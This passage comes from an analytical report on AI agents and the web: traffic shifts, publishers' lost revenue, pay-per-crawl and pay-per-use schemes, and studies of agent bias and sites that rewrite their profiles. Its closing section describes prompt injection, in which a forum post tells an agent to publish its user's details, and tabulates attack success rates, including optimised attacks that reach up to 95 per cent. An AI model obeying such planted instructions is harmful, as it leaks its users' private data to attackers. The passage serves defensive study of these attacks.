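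The ranking soon changed. OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August and moved its browser functions into the ChatGPT desktop app. HUMAN Security measured ChatGPT Agent at 19.8 per cent of agent traffic that month, up from 6 per cent in July, while Comet fell to 40.7 per cent. One company's product decision can shift the measured traffic this much, so the split is a poor guide to which agents people will use next year.

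About 79 per cent of June's agent traffic went to what HUMAN calls product and search pages, and only 2.3 per cent to checkout and payment. HUMAN concludes that people use agents mainly for research. This is probably right, but the two figures exaggerate the gap between research and buying. The first category includes reading articles, which involves no purchase, and a shopper may view many product pages but perhaps only one payment page. If an agent viewed ten product pages on each shopping trip and one checkout page for each purchase, these figures would mean that more than a quarter of trips reached checkout.

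Agents seem to be moving beyond public pages. DataDome counted 11.9 million AI bot requests to login pages in January 2026 and 99.7 million in June. Some of these may come from agents logging in for their users, and others from criminals testing stolen passwords, which looks much the same to a server. Site owners have responded by blocking more agent traffic. On HUMAN's network, the share they blocked rose from 8.9 per cent in May to 21 per cent in June.

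### How answers replace visits

A shop still makes a sale when an agent orders a pump, but a newspaper earns nothing when an agent summarises its article unless the user clicks through. The old exchange, in which search engines copied pages and sent visitors in return, therefore breaks down first for sites that depend on advertising.

One measure of the imbalance is the number of pages a company crawls for each visitor it sends. In mid-2025 this was 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic, according to EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping*. PPC Land gives Cloudflare's later figures for July 2025 as 1,091 and 38,000. Anthropic's ratio fell by almost half between the two reports, so the measure is not very stable. It also includes pages crawled for training, which was never going to produce visits. The true ratios are probably lower, because websites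 may not be able to tell when a visitor came from a chatbot's app. But even at a tenth of the July figures, OpenAI would crawl about 109 pages for every visit and Anthropic 3,800.

Most evidence on what readers do comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of some results pages. PPC Land describes a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. When a results page had a summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits and a link in the summary on only 1 per cent. When it had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits. Google called the method flawed and the set of queries skewed. People might also have clicked less on searches that trigger a summary even if none had appeared, which the study doesn't rule out.

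Other studies have also linked AI Overviews to fewer clicks. The search-marketing firm Ahrefs reported a 34.5 per cent fall in clicks on the top result in April 2025, and a 58 per cent fall in an analysis published in February 2026. Seer Interactive found a 61 per cent drop in click-through rates on queries with AI Overviews among 42 client organisations. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites publishers who report losing 70 to 80 per cent of their search traffic, though these are presumably among the worst affected.

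Human traffic is falling mainly on sites whose product is information that an AI can fit into an answer. Weiss and colleagues at Cloudflare found that it had fallen by as much as 40 per cent in less than a year, but only in some of the most heavily crawled categories. On DataDome's customer sites, malicious bot traffic grew 124 per cent in a year, more than nine times as fast as human traffic, which means human traffic there still grew by up to about 13 per cent.

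Google can impose terms on these sites that no other AI company can. It still supplies about 88 per cent of referral traffic, and Weiss and colleagues complain that it uses the same crawler for search and for its AI products. A publisher can block OpenAI's training crawler and still appear in ChatGPT's search, but if it blocks Google's crawler to stay out of AI summaries, it loses most of its remaining visitors. Cloudflare has an obvious interest in this argument, since it can't sell Google access to pages that Google already gets for free. The argument is still strong, because a publisher can charge for its pages only if it can withhold them without losing too many visitors.

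Wikipedia has no advertising revenue to lose, but it still has to pay for servers. Le Hegaret quotes Bernadette Meehan, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief executive, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that scraping "takes a toll on our infrastructure". In April 2025, the foundation reported that bots made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular articles, so Wikimedia keeps copies of these close to readers. Bots also read obscure articles, which its central data centres have to supply each time. Research by Cloudflare and the university ETH Zurich, covered by PPC Land, describes the same problem more generally. More than 90 per cent of the pages that large crawlers process have unique content, so storing popular pages does little to reduce the load.

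Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the requests from legitimate crawlers are wasted on pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

### Paying for licences, crawls and uses

Licensing is the oldest way to replace the revenue publishers lose when fewer people visit their sites. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Few of the sums are public, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times Company $20 million to $25 million a year. Very few publishers have an archive valuable enough to justify an AI company's legal costs in negotiating a deal, and a hobbyist's recipe site does not. Even Cloudflare, which promotes this market, considers licensing unlikely to replace all the lost revenue.

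Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, launched as a private beta in July 2025, was supposed to work without negotiation. For each crawler, the site's owner chooses to allow it, block it or charge a set price. A paid visit goes like this:

1. The crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare's server returns the status code 402, "Payment Required", with the price. The web's designers reserved this code for digital payments long ago, but hardly anyone used it.
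3. The crawler requests the page again, this time proving its identity and agreeing to pay.
4. The server sends the page. Cloudflare later adds up all such requests, charges the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the publisher.

Early participants included Condé Nast, *Time*, the Associated Press and *Fortune*, according to EMARKETER. The system was still in private beta that December, when Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced more flexible pricing and a way for crawlers to find participating sites. Cloudflare has not released a figure for what publishers earned.

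In July 2026 Cloudflare decided that crawls were the wrong thing to charge for, because an AI company might fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it every day and never use it. The replacement, described in Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), went into beta on 30 September. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. Ceramic.ai, a search company and one of the partners, pays when a page appears in its results. Another partner, You.com, lets agents buy a single piece of premium content when they need it. PPC Land notes that neither arrangement came with published prices.

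Paying for use is fairer in principle but harder to check. A publisher can count crawls in its own server records but not answers in someone else's chatbot, so it gets paid for the uses that buyers report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). Buyers have an incentive to underreport. Record companies and authors have long had similar arrangements, but their contracts usually let them audit the accounts.

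Cloudflare has built a separate system for agents. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* describes how it can charge for any page or tool through x402, a protocol that attaches a payment to HTTP's old 402 "Payment Required" code. The payments use stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency, because card fees would exceed a payment of less than a cent. Cloudflare argues that this pricing suits agents because they can approve thousands of tiny payments, which a person would find unbearable.

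Uptake is modest so far. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names three sellers: Ceramic.ai, the investors' social network Stocktwits and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway. They charge for model tokens, APIs and MCP tools, and none is a publisher selling articles. When Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August, owners could reserve a wallet name but couldn't yet add money, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. The wallets are designed to let a person set an agent's allowance, approved sellers and maximum payment.

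Perhaps the most promising payments so far are those that reduce crawling. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays for hints that tell its crawler when a page has changed. Both sides save money when a crawler skips an unchanged page, so the arrangement doesn't depend on generosity, but it doesn't replace the readers that sites have lost. Prince, Cloudflare's CEO, also suggested that sites might charge agents less if they explained why they were visiting.

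### Telling software what it may do

Site owners who don't use Cloudflare can state their terms with Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format that Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies backed in September 2025. The owner adds a link in robots.txt to a file of licence terms, which might allow free use with attribution, or require a payment for each crawl or for each answer that uses the page. A non-profit collective can then negotiate for many publishers at once, much as songwriters' societies do. This could help the recipe site, which has no bargaining power alone. But a crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore the licence terms too, so publishers still need blocking or a court to enforce them.

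The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols, is drafting a vocabulary for sites to state their preferences about AI. A site could permit search but refuse training, in terms that every crawler would interpret the same way. This addresses a weakness of robots.txt, which lets sites specify crawlers and paths but not purposes. The vocabulary wouldn't set a price or block access. Le Hegaret cites the draft when he concludes that rules set by servers fall short of controlling requests from AI crawlers and agents.

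Cloudflare has started to enforce a similar distinction. FutureCIO reports that Cloudflare's default policy for new customers, which was due to start on 15 September 2026, separates AI search, agent use and training. Prince hopes this will push companies that use one crawler for several purposes to use a separate crawler for each.

*Towards an Agent-First Web*, a June 2026 proposal by Eranga Bandara of Old Dominion University and colleagues, goes further and suggests terms specifically for agents. Agents would state with each request who they are, which human they represent and what they intend to do. The site would publish a file called agents.txt, with different terms for different purposes. It would limit how fast each agent could make requests instead of blocking all agents.

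Bandara and colleagues also reject charging for every query. They propose that an agent should pay what the person it represents would pay. If a page is free to read, the person's agent can read it for free, up to a rate limit. Paid access would work by subscription, measured in tokens instead of page views. For example, a subscriber might get a million tokens of text a month, enough for about 500 articles of 2,000 tokens each. They compare the free and paid tiers to open-source and proprietary software, since companies have made money from proprietary programs for decades while open-source ones were free to use.

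The analogy with open-source software leaves out how publishers make money from free pages. Copying an open-source program costs its author almost nothing, but when an agent reads a free news article in place of a person, the publisher loses the advertising revenue from that visit. If the agent owes only what its user would have paid in cash, the publisher gets nothing to replace that revenue. The free tier therefore works best for organisations that want their pages read anyway, such as shops, governments and companies that publish manuals.

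A site also has to trust what an agent declares about its purpose, so a company collecting data to resell could say it was helping a student with homework. Charging by the token rewards long articles over short ones, which is the opposite of what readers want from an agent.

### What a page would have to cost

Suppose a site earns 10 dollars from adverts per 1,000 visits, or one cent per visit. All the numbers in this example are invented. Agents replace 300 of those visits, so the site loses 3 dollars. Each replaced visit causes two fetches, because the agent opens a list and then an article. The agents make 600 fetches in total, and the site breaks even if each one pays

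$$\frac{\$3.00}{600}=\$0.005,$$

or half a cent. The number of replaced visits turns out not to matter. If agents replaced 600 visits, the loss and the number of fetches would both double. What matters is the revenue per visit, $r$, the number of fetches per replaced visit, $k$, and the share of fetches that actually pay, $f$:

$$p=\frac{r}{k\,f}$$

| Change to the example | Price needed per fetch |
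|---|---|
| None | 0.5 cents |
| The agent makes ten fetches per replaced visit | 0.1 cents |
| Only a quarter of fetches pay | 2 cents |
| An AI company stores the page, and one fetch replaces 50 visits | 50 cents |

The last row supports charging by use. No crawler operator would pay 50 cents for an ordinary page without knowing whether anyone would ask about it, but a cent for each answer that uses the page would bring the publisher the same income. The row above it supports blocking, because every unpaid fetch raises the price of the paid ones. These prices exclude the cost of serving the pages and any fee for handling the payment.

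Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* imagines a recipe site that never made a profit from adverts but could by charging a fraction of a cent per fetch. At half a cent per page, an agent that read 40 pages to plan a dinner would spend 20 cents. That is not trivial compared with the 47 cents that the model behind Asana's browser agent costs in an average run, and somebody would have to add it to the user's bill.

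Competition is a bigger obstacle for the recipe site. A person chooses a recipe partly by habit and seldom compares forty of them. An agent can easily compare that many, and if thousands of other sites offer a decent lasagne recipe for free, it has little reason to pay for this one. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a much better position to charge. Omar's parts shop would be foolish to charge at all, because the agent reading its pages may be about to buy a pump.

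## What happens when every site answers through its own agent?

A publisher that can't collect payment for its pages could stop serving them and have a content agent answer questions from them instead. In *AgentWebBench*, Shanshan Zhong, Kate Shen and Chenyan Xiong tested how a user's agent would perform if every site did this. They posted the paper in April 2026 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They call the content agents "gatekeeper" AIs in their lay summary.

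### One hundred sites, one hundred agents

The test uses the 100 sites with the most English pages in ClueWeb22-B, a 2022 copy of frequently visited parts of the web, for a total of 18,427,770 documents. Each site has a content agent with a search index of that site alone. The user agent starts with a short description of every site, chooses which content agents to question and can ask follow-up questions. A content agent runs its own searches and sends back a summary with the documents it found.

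| Task | Size | What the user agent produces | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 354 queries | A ranked list of pages | NDCG |
| Web recommendation | 281 browsing histories | Pages the person may open next | NDCG |
| Question answering | 53 questions | A short answer | Accuracy, according to a language model |
| Deep research | 331 questions | A long report | Share of key points covered |

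The researchers ran the tasks with central search as a baseline and with three strategies for a web divided into separate sites:

- Central search: the user agent searches one index of all 18.4 million documents.
- Sites chosen by similarity: a program picks the sites whose content is closest to the query, and a plain retrieval tool searches them.
- Sites chosen by the model: the language model reads the descriptions and picks the sites, and the same tool searches them.
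- Content agents: the model picks the sites and has to question their agents.

NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, measures how near the top of a list the useful pages are. Each page has a grade $g$, and a page further down counts for less:

$$\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

Suppose two pages are useful for a query, one graded 3 and the other 2. An agent lists the grade-2 page first, a useless page second and the grade-3 page third. The sum is 2/1 + 0 + 3/2 = 3.5. The best order would give 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so the score is 3.5/4.26 = 0.82, or 82 on the 100-point scale that these papers use. If only one page is right, the score is 100 when it comes first, 63 when second, 50 when third and 0 when it is missing.

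### Better than central search at questions, perhaps

Zhong and her co-authors tested seven models. The table gives NDCG@5 for web search and the number of correct answers out of 53. "Tool" means the model chose the sites and the plain retrieval tool searched them.

| Model | Search: central | Search: tool | Search: content agents | Answers: central | Answers: tool | Answers: content agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
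| Qwen3-4B | 47.65 | 33.21 | 27.04 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.59 | 31.12 | 27.90 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.90 | 33.29 | 29.72 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 48.78 | 34.30 | 34.04 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.37 | 36.17 | 34.23 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.09 | 42.55 | 42.30 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.77 | 49.07 | 47.08 | 32 | 36 | 36 |

On web search, every model did worse through content agents than with central search. The gap was 20.6 points for the smallest model and 6.7 for Gemini. Most of Gemini's loss came from dividing the web into separate sites, since its score had already dropped 4.7 points with the plain tool. Adding content agents lowered it by another 2. Ordinary retrieval from the central index, without a language model, scored 51.04, higher than any of the seven models scored through content agents.

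Question answering looks more favourable to content agents. Gemini answered 67.92 per cent of questions correctly through content agents and 60.38 per cent through central search. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gain to its chance to gather evidence in several rounds, but the difference is only four questions. Even if content agents got everything right that central search did, plus four more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Gemini also got 36 questions right with both content agents and the plain tool, so the conversation with content agents added nothing to its accuracy. Across all seven models, content agents led by 124 correct answers to 116, but central search did better with three of the models.

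In deep research, the simplest of the three strategies for divided sites was to choose sites by similarity and search them with the tool. With all seven models, it covered more key points than the other two strategies or central search. Every method did poorly at web recommendation. In one case, the page to predict was a bug report on GitHub, and the person had been reading about cold sores, Flintstones vitamins and Formula 1 memes.

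Better models would probably narrow the gap on search. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 34.23 through content agents when it reasoned before answering and 12.39 when it didn't, while its central search score hardly changed. All seven models are now well behind the best available. Splitting search across sites would still hurt results somewhat, because a user agent that skips the right site can't find the right page.

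### Where the searches failed

The researchers attributed a failed search or recommendation to the user agent if it had never contacted the site with the target page, and to the content agents otherwise. By this rule, the user agent caused 60 per cent of failed searches with Qwen3-4B but only 31 per cent with Gemini. Stronger models choose sites better, so a larger share of their failures happens inside the site.

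Gemini's handling of the query "dbl design" shows how one poor choice can lead to worse ones. The target was the Instagram page of a business called DBL Design, but Gemini treated DBL as an abbreviation and queried sites including Wikipedia, Britannica and ScienceDirect about design-based learning. It then moved on to diffusion boundary layers in fuel cells for ship hulls, and never queried Instagram.

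For the query "uninstall trend micro", it chose the right site, Microsoft's support forum. The forum's content agent returned three threads about removing the program, but not the target thread. Any of the three might have satisfied a person. The targets come from records of which pages people clicked in ordinary search, so the scores probably understate how useful the results were for both central search and content agents.

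For question answering, another language model judged whether the retrieved material supported the wrong answer. It attributed 16 of Gemini's 17 errors to the user agent. One question asked what Plato's analogy of the sun compares to the Form of the Good for its role in enabling knowledge. Both content agents explained that the sun gives light and so lets the eye see. Gemini answered "the Sun", but the expected answer was "light".

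The choice of sites limits the test more than the old pages do. A user agent can read 100 descriptions but not a description of every site on the web. The 100 largest sites also overlap a lot, so another site can often fill in for one that answers badly. A parts shop with the only manual for an old dishwasher would be harder to replace. The test is also limited because its content agents had nothing to sell.

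### Fewer sources in each answer

Content agents also changed which sites the research reports cited. Gemini's reports cited an average of 8.2 sites with central search and 4.0 with content agents. Wikipedia received about a quarter of the citations. The average fell from 6.7 sites to 5.1 for GPT-5-mini and from 6.6 to 3.6 for DeepSeek. The smallest Qwen model cited no sources in 31 per cent of its reports.

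The choice of sites, rather than the conversation with content agents, is probably the main cause of the narrowing in citations. Wikipedia and academic publishers gained citations in much the same way when Gemini chose the sites but searched them with the plain tool. When a program chose sites by similarity, newspapers and magazines gained instead. A language model choosing from a list of descriptions seems to favour famous reference works. Some of the sites that lost citations were homework services such as Brainly and Course Hero, so part of the narrowing may be an improvement.

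AI search products, which read ordinary pages, also cite few sources per answer. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that they cited an average of 4.3 web addresses from 3.4 domains, compared with 10.3 addresses from 7.3 domains for traditional search engines. Some of that difference was inevitable because a page of search results is a list of links.

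*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured how concentrated citations were across many answers using the Gini index, which is 0 if every cited domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single domain gets nearly all of them. ChatGPT scored 0.65, Gemini 0.60, Perplexity 0.56 and Copilot 0.49. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examined 17,211 citations of 6,356 domains and also found that each platform repeatedly cited a small set of domains, which differed from one platform to another.

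Other evidence points towards more variety. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that 89 per cent of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most popular, compared with 81 to 86 per cent of those that AI search products cited. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found little overlap between Google's results and the sources of AI answers for 1,000 queries such as "best reviewed airlines this season". These findings are compatible with the others, because an AI product can repeatedly cite a few sites that are more obscure than Google's. A site that ranks well on Google may get no citations from an assistant, and vice versa.

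### What else sways an agent's choice

An agent's choice can depend on things that don't matter to its user. The 2025 experiment with edited tool descriptions showed that wording is one of them. *BiasBusters* (2025) gave models several interfaces that did the same job, so an unbiased model would have spread its requests evenly. For looking up map coordinates, every model sent most of its requests to a single provider, though not always the same one. Models tended either to keep choosing the same provider or to choose by position in the list. Larger models were less biased.

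*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran a similar experiment with shopping, randomly shuffling the products on a page and varying prices, ratings and labels such as "sponsored". Position alone greatly changed how often an agent chose a product. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. A seller could lose much of its market share overnight because of such an update.

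Speed can matter too. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customer's benefit from a purchase was

$$U=V\times F-P,$$

where $P$ is the price and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. If Jane wants tacos that usually cost 10 dollars, at a restaurant with parking, the right meal is worth 20 dollars to her. Paying 11 dollars for it leaves her 9 dollars better off. Paying 8 dollars at a restaurant without parking leaves her 8 dollars worse off.

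When agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced that total by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

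These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may not have the same biases. They may still be biased, though, since the update to Gemini changed the direction of its bias without removing it.

### Sellers that exaggerate

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined sellers that choose their wording deliberately. In the simulation, a shopper's agent asked six online platforms to each offer one product and explain why it suited the request. The agent then showed the shopper a ranked list of three. The products and shopping histories came from Amazon reviews, so the researchers knew one product the real customer had bought and rated highly.

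That product was among the candidates nearly nine times in ten when the agent asked every platform, but only about one time in five when the shopper picked one platform. Much of this gain follows from the set-up, because most products were on a single platform and the shopper picked one at random, whereas real shoppers usually have some idea of which platforms sell what they want. When the number of platforms grew from 6 to 24, the product was among the candidates 8 percentage points more often, but purchases of it fell by 13 points because it had more rivals for three places.

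A third of the platforms exaggerated by writing confidently and playing down drawbacks, though they invented no facts. Their products took 73 to 78 per cent of first places. The researchers then let each agent keep notes on whether its user's experience after buying had matched the platform's earlier claims. The exaggerators' share fell to 36 to 41 per cent, close to the third they would have had by chance. Purchases of the right product rose by about 6 percentage points.

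### When sites rewrite their own profiles

The platforms in that simulation never changed their style. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) lets sites learn from experience. Xiong worked on both this study and *AgentWebBench*, and both use the same 100 sites. The study's simulator, WildRegistry, replays real requests from DeepResearchGym's logs in their original order. The main run covers 60 days and scores 4,675 requests.

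Each site has a profile of up to 75 words. Ten of the 100 sites may rewrite theirs, and the other 90 keep the original. Each simulated day goes like this:

1. For each request, the user agent reads the profiles and selects sites to question. It hasn't seen any of their documents yet.
2. The selected content agents return documents, and the final answer cites some of them in order.
3. At the end of the day, each of the ten sites reviews its own record: the requests it received, the documents it returned and whether the answer cited them. It learns nothing about other sites or about requests it didn't receive.
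4. It may add up to eight terms from that record to its profile. Academia.edu, for example, added "Also consider this site for query families involving research, sustainability".

Guo and colleagues model this as a repeated game in which the two sides want different things. Suppose an answer $q$ cites documents $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ and $\nu_i$ is the weight of position $i$. The weights fall with position and add up to 1. A site $w$ wants exposure $E$, and the user wants relevance $J$:

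$$E(w,q)=\sum_{i:\,d_i\text{ from }w}\nu_i,\qquad J(q)=\sum_i\nu_i\,\text{rel}(q,d_i)$$

If a site takes over weight $\alpha$ from another, and the relevance at that position changes from $r^-$ to $r^+$, then

$$\Delta E=\alpha,\qquad \Delta J=\alpha\,(r^+-r^-).$$

With two citations, the second position has a weight of 0.39. If a grade 1 document replaces a grade 3 document there, the newly cited site gains 0.39 in exposure and the user loses 0.77 in relevance. The site's record includes only the gain in exposure, so the site keeps the profile that produced it.

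Over the 60 days, the ten sites' exposure rose by 48.6 per cent, from 5.11 to 7.60 per 100 requests. The quality of site selection fell from 51.91 to 50.66 on the NDCG scale, a loss of 1.25 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 1.83). By the last 20 days the profiles had almost stopped changing, so the market wasn't correcting itself. Guo and colleagues call this a harmful approximate equilibrium. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because the profiles had settled under only one method of rewriting, and a site might still have gained by trying another.

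The loss is small but varies, at 0.40 points in one repeat run and 1.15 in another. With a small Qwen model in every role, rewriting raised exposure without lowering selection quality. Rewriting also spread selections over more sites, so competition between profiles can reduce the concentration found in *AgentWebBench*.

### Rewarding sites for what they delivered

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called Delivery-Evidence Credit, or DEC. The platform that runs the user agent keeps a record of which sites' documents ended up in answers, and uses it for each new request:

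1. It looks for earlier requests that expressed the same need. A language model discards those that only share a topic.
2. If an answer to one of those requests cited a document from a site, and the title fits the new request, the platform adds a note to that site's profile with the old request and the title. This step is called Credit.
3. The user agent selects sites from the profiles and notes.
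4. The platform removes a selected site if it has changed its profile and has repeatedly failed on similar requests. This step is called Withhold.
5. At most one vacant place goes to the next site in the user agent's ranking that has a past citation.

The set of sites that Withhold removes is

$$W^-(q)=\{w\in L^0(q):\ \rho_t(w)\neq\rho_1(w),\ \text{Cite}(q,w)=0,\ \text{Sel}(q,w)\geq 2\}.$$

Here $L^0(q)$ is the user agent's initial selection, $\rho_1(w)$ and $\rho_t(w)$ are the site's original and current profiles, $\text{Sel}$ counts how often the user agent selected the site for similar requests, and $\text{Cite}$ counts the site's documents cited in answers to those requests.

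One request was about the history of golf tourism in Spain. The user agent selected Academia.edu along with Wikipedia and three other academic sites. Academia.edu had been selected for similar requests before, but no answer had used its documents. Withhold removed Academia.edu, and the *Guardian* took its place because an earlier answer on Spanish golf courses had cited one of its articles. The quality of the selection rose from 75.73 to 81.91.

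The table gives the results over 60 days:

| Policy | Site selection, NDCG@5 | Cited documents, NDCG@5 | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rewrites | 51.91 | 41.32 | 5.11 |
| Ten sites rewrite | 50.66 | 40.85 | 7.60 |
| Rewriting with Withhold only | 50.87 | 41.12 | 7.14 |
| Rewriting with Credit only | 52.06 | 41.20 | 6.36 |
| Rewriting with both (DEC) | 52.80 | 41.56 | 7.34 |

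DEC raised the quality of selection by 2.14 points compared with rewriting alone, and by 0.89 points compared with no rewriting. The ten sites kept about 90 per cent of their extra exposure. Their profiles also matched their past delivery more closely. A site earns further evidence only on subjects where answers use its documents, so those subjects come to fill its profile. By the end, the share of terms with no past delivery behind them was 43.8 per cent lower than under rewriting alone.

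To combine the two sides into one number, the researchers convert exposure into points of selection quality. Rewriting cost users 1.25 points and gave the ten sites 2.49 units of exposure, so one unit is worth 1.25/2.49, or about 0.50 points. DEC's "Welfare Gain" over plain rewriting is therefore

$$(52.80-50.66)+0.50\times(7.34-7.60)=2.01.$$

This exchange rate describes what happened in the simulation and isn't necessarily fair. But DEC improved both selection and the ten sites' exposure compared with no rewriting, so that comparison doesn't depend on the rate. The sum also leaves out the 90 sites that never rewrote their profiles, which together lost about as much exposure as the ten gained.

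Users might not notice the improvement from DEC. When a language model graded full answers, the average correctness score rose only from 4.554 under plain rewriting to 4.571 under DEC. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, DEC selected better sites, but the cited documents were no better. In a run that let sites add more than eight terms, rewriting lowered selection quality more, to 49.68. DEC raised it to 51.21, still below the level with no rewriting.

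DEC also has a loophole. Withhold applies only to sites that have changed their profiles, so it doesn't affect a site that exaggerates from the first day and never edits its profile. A separate filter checks profiles for outright commands to the user agent, but it doesn't catch ordinary exaggeration.

Keeping records doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues also tried ranking sites by a reputation score based on how often answers had used their documents. In a 30-day run, this cut the quality of selection from 51.01 to 41.95. Counting only related requests gave 49.17, and putting the whole history into the model's instructions gave 46.12, both worse than using no reputation score. Yet the shopping agents in Hong and colleagues' simulation did well with simple notes on each platform, probably because the platforms that exaggerated did so about everything, so one bad experience predicted the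 next. A single score can't show that the *Guardian* may be a good source on Spanish golf courses and a poor one on fuel cells.

The two remedies also keep their records in different places. In the shopping simulation, each agent learns only from its own user's purchases, so a new user's agent starts with no defence against exaggeration. DEC pools the requests of all users, which gives it more evidence sooner. But the platform then holds a record of what everyone asked, and its notes can show one person's past request to another person's agent, though without naming them.

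## Can users and websites trust an agent?

A content agent that exaggerates might sell Omar the wrong pump. An instruction planted on a web page could do him much more harm, because his agent may have access to his inbox and his card. The parts shop also takes a risk when it admits Omar's agent, since it can't easily tell the agent from a program that tests stolen passwords.

### Instructions from strangers

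Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a page as one stream of text. Suppose Omar asks his agent to find his dishwasher receipt in his email and then look for repair advice. The agent reads the receipt, opens a forum, and finds a post where an attacker has written instructions for AI agents to reply with their users' details. A person would ignore the post, but the model may treat it as part of the task. The agent would then publish Omar's address from his account, without the attacker having to steal his password or break into the forum.

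Browsers have long prevented web pages from doing this to one another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, explain the rule. The origin of a page $w$ consists of the scheme (such as https), the host name and the port number in its address:

$$o(w)=(\text{scheme}(w),\ \text{host}(w),\ \text{port}(w))$$

A script on page $w_k$ may read data that belongs to page $w_s$ only if the two pages have the same origin, $o(w_k)=o(w_s)$. A script on the forum therefore can't read Omar's email, even if both are open in the same browser. Omar can still copy a line from an email and paste it into the forum, because that is his own decision.

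Browsers enforce a same-origin rule, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another. An agent can leak that data to an attacker without breaking the rule, because what it read in the user's inbox stays in its history when it moves on to a forum.

Le Hegaret compares this with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts code into a page on a site the victim trusts, and the victim's browser runs it with that site's rights. With an agent, ordinary text in a page, a document or a tool's response can have the same effect. Cross-site scripting requires a flaw in the site that holds the data, which the site's developers can fix by making sure that submitted text never runs as code. Attacks on agents are worse in this respect, because the misleading text can be on the attacker's own page, which leaves Omar's email provider with nothing to fix.

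### How often the attacks work

Studies from 2026 report very different success rates for attacks on agents. Wang and colleagues built imitation websites and had agents handle private data on one, such as an airline or pharmacy site, then sent the agents to a second site containing a planted instruction to reveal the data. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested handwritten attacks on multi-step web tasks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from real web pages that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. It replayed them unchanged, then used a program to rewrite each failed attack based on how the agent had responded.

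| Study | Agents | Planted text | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Handwritten | 0 of 140 |
| Chen and colleagues | Several models | Copied from real websites | A few per cent |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Handwritten | 99 of 150 |
| Chen and colleagues | Several models | Rewritten after each failure | 79 per cent on average, up to 95 per cent |

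Saban argues that the high success rates in earlier papers come mostly from retired models and from attack text optimised by a program. That fits the difference between Chen and colleagues' two results, but it doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' result, because their handwritten attacks also worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The kind of page also seems to matter a lot. In tests of GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, the attack worked in 3 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the data at stake, when the attacker could only post on an imitation of Reddit. It worked in 81 to 100 per cent of runs when the attacker owned a whole online form. This may be because answering the form's questions is part of the task the agent was given.

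The replayed attacks are probably the best guide to what agents meet on the web today, and the rewritten ones to what a determined attacker could do. Saban's zero success rate is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6 per cent. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts would still affect about 100 users if 10,000 agents read the page.

A model that resists attacks in a browser may not resist them in other work. In a separate test of coding agents, the models that had resisted all 140 of Saban's browser attacks followed planted instructions up to 100 per cent of the time.

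### Catching or containing an injection

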